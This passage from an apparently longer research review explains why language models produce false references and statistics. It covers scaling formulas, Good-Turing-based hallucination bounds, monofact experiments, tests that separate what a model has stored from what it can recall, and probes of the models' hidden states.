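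On this account, repetition in training strengthens a concept's signal, and the model recalls the concept if that signal is stronger than the interference. Smith and colleagues assume that the signal grows as a power of frequency and that the number of dimensions grows as a power of model size. The logarithm of the ratio between signal and interference is then a sum of log P and log S, as in the formula. They describe this as motivation for the formula, not proof, because their data cannot test the assumptions separately. Another mechanism in which size and frequency both help might fit equally well.

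The references show the pattern this account predicts. Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 listed, the median citation count was 2,419 for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the base version with 405 billion, so the larger model listed more obscure papers. The smallest models had learned few references and repeated them. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication.

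### How well the formula fits

Across the 16 models and 24 topics, the formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works on the topic adds 18%. Much of the remainder probably reflects differences in training. The formula predicts identical scores for the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, but their average quality was 0.61 and 0.45, respectively.

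Smith and colleagues also report that the fit rises to between 74% and 94% within single families of models. These fits relate each model's average quality to its size, and the comparable figure for all 16 models is 79%, so restricting the comparison to one family improves the fit much less than a comparison with the 60% would suggest. Each family also has only three to six models, and a line through three points, as for Qwen and Mistral, will often fit well by chance.

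DeepSeek V4 Pro was not among the 16 models, so it provides a partial check of the formula. The formula predicts 0.91 for climate change, where the model scored 0.90, and 0.56 for rural school dropout, where it scored 0.43. But across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between its quality and S was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, since nearly all its references were correct. A ceiling is a less convincing explanation for Grok 3, which had a correlation of −0.04 and an average quality of only 0.69. The relationship was clearer for the other models, and the median correlation across all 38 was 0.55.

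Extrapolation calls for the same caution. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and varying the coefficient *a* within its standard error of 0.09 gives a range of 18 to 66 trillion.

### From references to statistics

None of this work tests the kind of statistics that models fabricate, and Smith and colleagues say that numerical quantities remain untested. A model asked for ten references can choose the ones it knows best, but it can't choose the district when someone asks for a literacy rate. A higher S also doesn't necessarily mean that each fact is repeated more often, because a topic with more works has more facts to learn. The task is easier on large topics, since ten good references on climate change are a tiny fraction of more than a million, while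 ten on rural school dropout would be almost a third of everything that OpenAlex lists on the subject. Some of the low scores on narrow topics may therefore come from a shortage of papers to name.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, avoided both problems by asking GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 papers, given its title and year. For each paper, they combined the true authors and the names the model gave into one list, then measured what share of that list was wrong or missing from the model's answer. For papers with at most two citations, this error exceeded 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. After controls for field, year and number of authors, each doubling of citations reduced the odds of an error by about a third.

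This strongly supports the link between rarity and error, but another result from the same study complicates the explanation. When GPT-4o chose among four complete lists of authors, it scored 79% even on the papers with at most two citations, after a correction for lucky guesses. Its score fell when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, so some of its success came from associating researchers with fields. But the score was still far above chance, which suggests that GPT-4o had learned something about many papers whose authors it could not name.

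Both studies also required an answer. Smith and colleagues told the models to provide only the list, with no commentary, and Zhong and colleagues offered no option to say "unknown". The results therefore show how often a model is wrong when it has to answer, not whether it would choose to answer. Rarity alone cannot explain that choice, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were equally accurate on the American county statistics in LocalBench, but GPT-4o declined most of the questions and GPT-4.1 answered all of them.

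The nearly equal American and British scores in NaijaFacts rule out the simplest version of the view, that accuracy depends on how often a country appears in the training data. Since only joint mentions matter for rare facts, accuracy should depend on how often the figure appears together with its place, year and subject.

Nobody appears to have tested this by counting how often particular statistics occur in an open training corpus. Chan and colleagues come closest, but they counted country names rather than the countries' areas, and a model can rank two countries by area without having learned either figure. *Benford's Curse* cites earlier work that linked accuracy on numerical tasks to how often tokens appear in pretraining data, which is also a different measure.

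Numbers are hard to count with existing methods. An entity linker has no entry for 63.7, and the same digits may be a literacy rate in one document and a body weight in another. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that searching for an exact sentence gives only a minimum count, because a different punctuation mark or line break is enough to hide a copy. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, add that such a search also misses passages that express the same knowledge in other words, such as "nearly 64%" for 63.7%. A usable count would have to find the place, the year, the indicator and the value in the same document, including inside tables. The training text of the OLMo-2 models is public, so researchers could make such a count and compare it with those models' accuracy on the Nigerian, British and American questions.

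## The statistical argument that facts seen once force errors

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that even a model with a perfect memory would fabricate some figures, so weak memory of rare figures can't be the only cause. Some facts never appear in the training text, however large and accurate it is, and a model that predicts text well must sometimes write false statements in their place. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text gives an estimate of how often this happens.

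### Estimating what a sample has missed

The estimate comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Suppose someone draws 20 sentences at random from everything people write about literacy rates, and each sentence gives the rate of one district. (The counts are invented.)

| District | Sentences in the sample |
|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 3 |
| D | 2 |
| E, F, G, H and I | 1 each |

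Five of the 20 sentences are about districts that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate is that share, 5/20, so the next sentence has about a 25% chance of being about a district not in the sample.

Removing each sentence in turn and checking whether its district appears among the other 19 shows why this works. Districts A to D still appear, but E to I do not, so five of the 20 sentences name a district that someone who had read only the other 19 would not have seen. The 21st sentence should therefore have about a 25% chance of naming a new district. The 25% is a share of sentences, not of districts. Hundreds of districts may be missing from the sample, but people write about them so seldom that together they account for about a quarter of all such sentences.

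The estimate is poor for small samples and very good for large ones. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee that it has at least a 99% chance of lying within 1/N + 2.42√(ln 400 / N) of the true value, where N is the sample size. This margin is 1.37 for 20 sentences, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1, but only 0.0019 for ten million. The guarantee requires every sentence to be drawn independently from the same source.

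### A floor for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the training text. Their example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. They assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, the world does not change, and the model writes new documents without a prompt. They also assume that after training, every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true.

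The result depends on calibration, which Kalai and Vempala define by comparing how often a model writes a statement with how often the statement occurs in real text. A model is calibrated if, for any probability z, the statements it writes with probability z have an average probability of z in real text. This differs from another sense of calibration, in which a model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

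Suppose a model writes each of 1,000 statements with probability 0.0001, or 10% of its output in total. Five of the statements are true, and each makes up 2% of real text. The other 995 are false and never occur there. The average probability of the 1,000 statements in real text is 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001, which matches the probability the model gives each one. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated on this group, even though 99.5% of what it writes from the group is false.

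For a chance of at least 99%, the bound in words is:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

In symbols, with a chance of at least 1 − γ:

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e<sup>−s</sup>/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ) / n)

- g(H) is the probability that the model writes a false statement.
- MF, the monofact rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training documents, n.
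- Mis(g, p) is the miscalibration, from 0 to 1. To compute it, sort the statements into groups that the model writes with similar probability, and replace each statement's probability in real text with the average for its group. Then add up the absolute differences from the model's own probabilities and halve the total.
- e<sup>−s</sup> is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones.

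Facts missing from the training text make up about MF of real text, according to the Good-Turing estimate. A calibrated model must therefore give about that much total probability to statements it has not seen. Nearly all of those statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

No higher floor is possible in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude model that memorises every training fact, writes one of them at random with probability 1 − MF, and otherwise writes a random statement that is not in the training data. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most MF.

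Kalai and Vempala point out that the bound does not explain invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, such as a journal's website, an index and the author's CV, so the monofact rate for references should be too low to force many errors. They suggest limited model capacity as another cause, which fits the finding by Smith and colleagues that larger models list better references.

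The bound is also too weak for percentages. A rate with one decimal has 1,001 possible values, from 0.0 to 100.0, so there are 1,000 false statements for each true one. The third term is then 300/1,000, or 0.3, and subtracting it from a monofact rate of 20% makes the bound negative. The bound works best for statements with a huge number of false versions, such as the one about the sandwich.

### Adding questions and abstentions

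In 2025 Kalai and colleagues proved a version that handles percentages and also includes questions and abstentions. In their setting, the Arbitrary Facts model, the correct answer to each question c is drawn uniformly at random from that question's set of possible answers, independently of every other question. The training text contains N examples, each pairing a question with a reply. The reply is the correct answer with a probability fixed for each question, and "I don't know" otherwise. Neither reply counts as an error.

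A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. For any method of training a model, there is at least a 99% chance that:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer when questions appear as often as they do in the training text. |E<sub>c</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and min|E<sub>c</sub>| is the smallest such number across all questions. The term 2/min|E<sub>c</sub>| allows for lucky guesses, and the term with N allows for chance variation in the training data.

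The last term, δ, is a weaker measure of miscalibration than Mis. A reply counts as likely if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E<sub>c</sub>|. δ is the difference between the share of likely replies in the model's own output and their share in real text.

Take a singleton rate of 20%, ten million training examples, and questions whose answers are percentages with one decimal. The allowance for lucky guesses is 2/1,000, or 0.002. The natural logarithm of ten million is 16.12 and its square root is 3,162, so the allowance for chance is:

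(35 + 6 × 16.12)/3,162 = 0.042

The lower bound is 0.200 − 0.002 − 0.042 = 0.156, minus δ, so the model gives a wrong answer at least 15.6% of the time if δ is negligible. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of training data.

| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Floor, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 8.0% |
| 10 million | 0.042 | 15.6% |
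| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues also show that the lower bound on the error rate could not be much higher. They describe a simple calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training data, outputs "I don't know" as often as that phrase appears there, and otherwise guesses at random. With ten million examples, this model would make errors at most 20.4% of the time.

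That model answers every singleton correctly. All its errors come from questions whose answers never appeared in the training text, and the number of singletons matters only because it indicates how common such questions are. The theorem therefore does not explain why a model would get a figure wrong after reading it once. It applies to the Nigerian survey results in NaijaFacts if they are missing from the training text. If they appear there in a PDF table but the model did not retain them, the errors come from limited memory, which the theorem does not cover.

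### Why writing answers is harder than marking them

The proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. The task is to label question-and-answer pairs as valid or as errors. Half the pairs are valid and come from real text, and the other half join a question to a random wrong answer.

Any language model can do this labelling. Let K stand for min|E<sub>c</sub>|, and label an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/K. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in this setting:

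err ≥ 2 × (share of pairs labelled wrongly) − 2/K − δ

A model that has never seen a district's literacy rate might give each of the 1,001 possible values the same probability, 1/1,001. This is just below the threshold of 1/1,000, so the model labels every value an error. Half of the pairs are valid, so it mislabels 50% of the pairs. When asked to write the rate, it picks a wrong value 1,000 times in 1,001, or 99.9% of the time. The inequality gives a minimum of 2 × 0.5 − 0.002, or 99.8%, for this error rate.

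The factor of two holds more generally because both ways of mislabelling a pair have a counterpart in writing. The model labels a wrong answer valid only if it gives that answer a probability above 1/K when it writes. Wrong answers make up half the pile and are spread over at least K alternatives, so each one makes up at most 1/(2K) of the pile. The model therefore writes such answers at least twice as often as it mislabels them.

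If the model instead labels a valid answer an error, the argument relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives low-probability replies like this one about the same total share as real text does. For each question, only the correct answer and "I don't know" can be valid, and each gets at most 1/K, so almost all of that total must go to wrong answers. Valid pairs also make up only half the pile, which again gives the factor of two.

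Some mislabelling is unavoidable. If the training data doesn't contain the answer to a question, the model's probabilities cannot depend on the correct answer, so that answer can be treated as if it were picked at random after training. Whatever labels the model gives for that question, they will be wrong half the time on average. The floor is twice the mislabelling rate, so the factors of two and one half cancel, and the floor equals the probability that real text contains the answer to a question whose answer was missing from the training data. By the Good-Turing estimate, that probability is close to the singleton rate.

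The proof requires δ to be small, but it doesn't depend on the network's design or on its writing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should make δ small. If a model gives likely replies too much total probability, scaling those probabilities down slightly and the rest up would reduce its training error. Training keeps making such improvements until none is left, at which point δ is zero. As evidence, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

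### Exact digits and rough size

Statistics only partly fit the Arbitrary Facts model, which assumes that every possible value is equally likely to be correct. A district's literacy rate, for example, tends to be close to its neighbours' rates. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that if some people always eat the same lunch, a model can learn the habit and will hallucinate less about them. They list facts with "a mild systematic component" among the cases where their assumptions may fail.

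Suppose a model has learned from neighbouring districts only that the rate in district X is between 60.0% and 66.0%. That leaves 61 possible values, of which 60 are wrong. If every question were like this, the allowance for lucky guesses would rise from 0.002 to 2/60, or 0.033, and the floor in the worked case would fall from 15.6% to 12.5%. The model would still rarely give the exact figure, since a guess among 61 values is right less than 2% of the time, but it could correctly answer "between 60% and 66%".

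A model's score therefore depends heavily on how strict the marking is. If the true rate is 63.7%, LocalBench's 2% rule accepts any answer from 62.5% to 64.9%. That covers 25 of the 61 values in the right range, so a random guess among the 61 would be marked correct 41% of the time. The statistical argument explains why a model makes errors in the digits after the first one or two.

Some statistics, such as LocalBench's business rates, are not arbitrary, because a model could calculate them by dividing one figure it had learned by another. The model may get the division wrong, but Kalai and Vempala's argument does not imply that it must.

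### Varying the share of facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They assigned each fact a random number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts very many copies and most facts few. They then drew the training sample from all the copies. By changing how unequal the distribution was, they could produce samples in which almost no facts, or almost all, appeared exactly once.

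The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 facts from the film database IMDb and then generated 10,000 of its own. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model makes errors by joining parts of different facts. After an actor and a co-star, for example, it may name a film that the co-star made with someone else.

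As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Under the bound, a perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. But the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the monofact rate, so the minimum error rate it implied was lower. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data, so they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect, not a formula for predicting error rates.

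They then worked with transformers, the type of network behind current assistants, but used four small models from around 2019: two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer, and trained the models further on samples of these. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. When the rate was lower, the models learned faster and wrote fewer false biographies.

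Miao and Kearns also kept the monofact rate fixed and deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some randomly chosen training examples. This makes a model write those facts more often than their true frequency warrants. In the bigram models, repeating 312 of 5,000 examples halved the share of false statements in some cases. Repeating all 5,000 had no effect because the proportions stayed the same.

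The smaller T5 model trained on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%, with 5% of the examples repeated ten times during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose, and the rate of false statements fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular person's details stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but the rate of false statements stayed higher.

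The effect of timing differed between the two model families. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased false statements, while repeating them early reduced false statements by 8% to 10%. In the T5 models, early repetition made no difference to the final rate. Both results are compatible with the bound, because miscalibration only lowers the minimum error rate. Whether a model gets closer to that minimum depends on where the extra probability goes.

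This technique would do little for someone who asks for the literacy rate of district X. A model that writes freely can avoid errors by sticking to the facts it has seen most often, and Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition works by pushing it towards those facts. A model answering a specific question cannot switch to a more familiar fact. Their results fit this, since repetition reduced errors in free writing but did not improve answers to questions. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong.

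The experiments raise doubts about the common practice of removing duplicate documents from training data, which turns some facts that appeared several times into facts that appear once. Miao and Kearns argue that some duplication may be worth keeping, though they acknowledge that too much could make it harder for a model to learn general rules.

### Models that escape the bound

The 20% is only an illustration, and neither theoretical paper measures the singleton rate for any kind of fact in a real training corpus. In a talk about the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". More text would not necessarily lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear once stays about the same as the collection grows.

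Real training data also violate the assumptions, since documents repeat one another, contain mistakes and state many facts each. Kalai and colleagues expect mistakes in the text to raise the error rate above the lower bound. Kalai and Vempala allow that other departures from the assumptions could lower it, and suggest that models might hallucinate less when each document contains several facts.

The most important limit is that the bound constrains only calibrated models, which in practice means models that have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never gives a wrong answer. The bound does not rule this out because the program is badly calibrated, since it abstains on questions that real text answers. In the worked case with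 ten million examples, a model that made no errors would need a calibration error δ of at least 0.156. In a summary for OpenAI, they conclude that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

Adding plenty of abstentions to the pretraining text would not be enough to teach a model to abstain whenever it hasn't seen a fact. The theorem already allows for abstentions in the text, as Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. Suppose that 30% of the documents that discuss a district's literacy rate describe it as unknown and 70% give a figure. A calibrated model that has never seen the rate for district X copies those proportions, so it answers "I don't know" 30% of the time and makes up a figure the other 70%. "I don't know" is by far its most probable single reply, because the 70% is spread over 1,001 values at about 0.07% each, but the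 model still fabricates a figure more often than it abstains.

The model would make fewer such errors if it abstained on exactly those questions whose answers it lacks, even where real text would give a figure. To do this it must give up calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense, which post-training can bring about. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence and write that models after post-training should be poorly calibrated. They blame the way tests are scored for such models' continued guessing.

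## The view that the figure is stored but cannot be recalled

When a model gets a figure wrong, the right one may still be stored in its parameters. Calderon and colleagues call this a *recall failure* and attribute most of the best models' errors to it. Recall failure would explain why GPT-4o could often pick out a paper's correct author list but could not name the authors unaided.

### Testing storage and recall separately

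A wrong answer does not show whether the model lacks the fact or cannot recall it, so Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately. To test storage, they gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article that contains the fact, stopping just before the answer. For example, the passage about the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of Friends Again formed it "along with bassist" and stops there. If the model continues with "Bobby Paterson", it has probably stored the name, since the name does not appear earlier in the passage. Assistants sometimes answer questions better than they continue documents, so a second version keeps the passage but replaces its last sentence with a question about the bassist. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model succeeds on either version.

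The recall test omits the passage and consists of four questions. Two ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in a conversational style. The other two are reverse questions, which give Paterson's name and ask for the band. The model is classed as *knowing* the fact only if it answers all four correctly.

Each model responded to every prompt eight times. The grade g(q) for a prompt q is the number of correct responses divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. Replies such as "I don't know" count as neither. The two definitions are then:

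- encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two prompts with the passage
- known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it

Many recent models can write intermediate text, which developers call thinking or reasoning, before they answer. Calderon and colleagues switched thinking off for the storage test because a model might otherwise work out an answer it had not stored. They asked the four questions both with and without thinking.

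They ran these tests on 13 models with 2,150 facts. The table gives the percentage of facts in each category for five of the models.

| Model | Encoded, recalled directly | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, not recalled | Not encoded, answered with thinking | Not encoded, not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
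| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%, but without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Missing facts were the main problem only for small models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts that the model had not encoded and could not answer questions about fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had encoded but could not recall even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

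The most direct evidence against the view that models never learned rare facts comes from Calderon and colleagues, who compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the common ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the common ones, a gap of 21 points. In other leading models, the recall gap was often more than 25 points. If models did badly on rare facts because they had not stored them, the encoding gap should have been the larger of the two.

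Reverse questions produced a similar contrast. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when it reversed that order. When the models only had to choose among four answers, reverse questions were no harder. The models had therefore stored some link between Paterson and the band that let them recognise the answer but not always produce it.

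### How thinking helps a model recall a fact

GPT-5 had encoded but could not directly recall 33.7% of the facts. Thinking recovered 21.5 of those 33.7 points, or 64%. It also produced the right answer for 0.8 of the 4.8 points that GPT-5 had not encoded, or 17%. Across the models trained to think, the recovery rate was 40–65% for encoded facts and 5–20% for facts that were not encoded.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored. Most of the models trained to think became more consistently correct when they did so. More varied answers alone would not explain this, because they would make one of the eight more likely to be right by luck but would not make a model right nearly every time. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only told to think step by step, became less consistent. Deduction from other facts probably explains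 little of the improvement either, since there is little to deduce about who played bass in a band.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated how reasoning helps a model recall facts. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of 1,000 factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. One question asked for the year in which the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With either its own reasoning or the long filler, it gave the correct year, 2018, but a single "Let me think." was not enough. The model evidently uses the extra tokens for computation that is unrelated to their meaning. On the first set of questions,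 accuracy fell again when the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the reasoning also matters. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but gave the right name after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts like these from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement that reasoning brings when a model has many attempts at a question.

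A model can also invent the related facts. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false statements and more wrong answers. But a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared several attempts at the same question. If a model is trying to recall a district's literacy rate, true rates for nearby years could presumably help it, while invented ones could mislead it.

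Models do not seem to make full use of reasoning when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that prompting GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that already reasons by default, to think step by step improved its recall by about one point on two sets of trivia questions. They also report that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can teach models to recall more of what they have stored.

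### How far the Wikipedia results apply to statistics

The encoding rates of 95–98% come from facts that were likely to produce a high result. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded so that they could test small models too. They took these facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to favour when assembling training data. A page with few visitors may therefore have had far more influence on a model than a table in a survey report. Calderon and colleagues call page views an imperfect stand-in for how often a fact occurs, and expect a direct count to show even stronger trends.

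The selection process also made statistics less likely to be included. The instructions for choosing facts exclude the median household income of the United States when the passage gives no year, because the value changes. They allow values tied to a year, such as the 2018 sales volume of an Indian bus-ticketing company. Some numbers were included, such as the area of a Pakistani district and the number of iPhone 11s sold by March 2022. But Calderon and colleagues also discarded any fact for which a model with web search returned more than one answer, which would exclude many statistics that agencies revise or define in several ways. The overall rates combine the remaining numbers with names, places and dates, and all the facts come from running prose.

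The scoring rules also widen the gap between encoding and knowledge, because a fact needs only one success out of two to count as encoded but four out of four to count as known. Suppose that a model had a 90% chance of succeeding on any prompt, with or without the passage, and that its results were independent. The shares would be:

encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known: 0.9⁴ = 66%

The model would appear to have lost access to a third of its facts, even though the passage had made no difference. The effect is smaller in practice because a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others. A fairer measure of what the passage adds would compare the model's answers to the question about the bassist with and without the passage. Someone who wants the literacy rate of district X also needs an answer only to that direct question, not to the reverse question of which district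 had a rate of 63.7%. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts, compared with 34% under the full definition.

### Reading statistics from inside the model

The best evidence about statistics themselves comes from a Bank of England paper, *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025), which examined what open models compute internally before they write a figure. It used nine statistics for 3,142 American counties, along with data on British, German and other European regions and on 1,986 American companies. The regional figures were for 2019 and the company figures for 2022, all before the end of the models' training data.

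The prompts had the form "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". As a model processes such a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*. In Llama 3 8B, the main model in the study, there are 32 layers and each list has 4,096 numbers. Buckmann and colleagues took the list for the last token of the prompt from layer 25, before the model had written any digit of its answer. They then fitted a linear formula, known as a *probe*, to estimate the statistic:

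estimate = b + w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>4096</sub>h<sub>4096</sub>

The h values are the numbers in the hidden state. The fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b, which are the same for every county, to bring the estimates close to the true figures for a set of training counties. Because there are more weights than counties, an unrestricted formula could fit the training counties perfectly and be useless for other counties. Buckmann and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

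They tested the probe only on counties it had not been fitted to. They divided the counties into five groups, fitted the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, until they had tested it on every group. They repeated this 25 times with different divisions. They kept each state's counties in the same group because otherwise the probe could have learned from some of Alabama's counties that unemployment was high there and used this to estimate the rest.

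The table compares the probe's estimates with the figures that Llama 3 8B wrote for American counties. The measure is the rank correlation between each set of estimates and the true figures.

| Statistic | Probe | Model's written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Personal income per person | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GDP per person | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
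| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The written answers were slightly better than the probe for population and unemployment, which many documents report. The probe's advantage was largest for uncommon statistics. The written answers put counties in almost random order by number of businesses per 100,000 people, although the hidden states contained enough information to rank them fairly well. In the German data, the correlation for the share of school leavers qualified to enter university was 0.65 for the probe and 0.07 for the written answers. Exceptions included the price-to-book ratio of companies, on which the written answers did better. Across all the county and company statistics, the probe's correlation was on average 0.16 higher for the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the average gap was larger for two smaller models.

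In its written answers, Llama 3 8B gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For other statistics, it repeated a few values for many counties. Counties in the same state usually received several different values, so the model was not simply giving each state a single figure. The probe's estimates did not cluster in this way, but they did not reproduce the exact figures either.

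### A stored figure or a good estimate

Buckmann and colleagues summarise their results by saying that language models know more than they say. This could mean that a model has stored a county's mortgage figure but fails to write it, or that it has learned what kind of place the county is, from which the probe can estimate the figure. The probe has an advantage over the model because it learns from true mortgage figures in other states. If the hidden state reflects that a county is poor and rural, the probe can learn how the rate of overdue mortgages in such counties usually differs from the rate elsewhere. It could then rank a new county well even if that county's rate had never been published.

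Even with only 25 true figures to train on, the probe had an average correlation 0.05 higher than that of the written answers. A version trained on all the other statistics, with no true values for the one it had to estimate, usually did worse than the written answers. But when the model's own written answers were added as rough training values, this version improved on those answers by an average of 0.072. Some of the information that the model fails to express therefore comes from the model itself, not from the true figures used to fit the probe.

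Several results suggest that this information is general knowledge of places, though this is less certain. Buckmann and colleagues say their method does not assume that the model has memorised the statistic. They recommend it for filling gaps in data, including figures that nobody has ever produced. In the American county data, adding information from the hidden states to standard gap-filling methods reduced the average error by 14%. They also fitted probes on figures for whole states and used them to estimate figures for counties. These estimates were better than the written answers on most statistics, though for population they were worse than random.

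The effect of reasoning also suggests that models estimate the county figures. If the figures were encoded like the Wikipedia facts, thinking should recover many of them. Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 with QwQ, a reasoning model built on it, both with 32 billion parameters. QwQ wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, against 8 for Qwen 2.5, but was not consistently more accurate, although it improved substantially on the three county statistics on which Qwen 2.5 was weakest. When QwQ considered overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it reasoned as someone would about a figure they had never seen. It put the national rate first at 3–4% and later at 1.8%, then reasoned that the county's economic problems might make its rate higher. The comparison is not conclusive, because QwQ is weaker than the leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested, and accuracy was measured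 by rank correlation, which does not show how often a model gives the exact figure.

The probe is therefore good evidence that a model can write a less accurate figure than its internal information allows, but little evidence that the model has stored the exact figure.

### An experiment to separate the two views

Both views predict more errors on rare figures, and under both, a model cannot have stored a figure that appears in no training document. Their predictions differ for a figure that appears in a few documents. Given the text that precedes the figure in the original document, the model should produce the figure if the problem is recall, but not if rarity prevented storage. The difference matters in practice because larger models and more documents help with storage, while thinking and better post-training help with recall.

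NaijaFacts cannot show whether a model never stored a figure or stored it but cannot recall it, because it tests models only with questions, not with the original passages. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts have the same limitation, since a model might store a fact from one document but need several to recall it when asked.

The decisive experiment would apply the storage test of Calderon and colleagues to statistics whose occurrences researchers had counted in a public body of training text, such as that of the OLMo-2 models. The researchers would give the model a document that contains the figure, cut off just before it, and separately ask for the figure in a plain question. The outcomes for figures that appear in only a few documents would have these meanings:

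| Completes the original text | Answers the question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The figure was too rare for the model to store |
| Yes | No | The model stored the figure but cannot recall it |
| Yes | Yes | The figure is stored and accessible |

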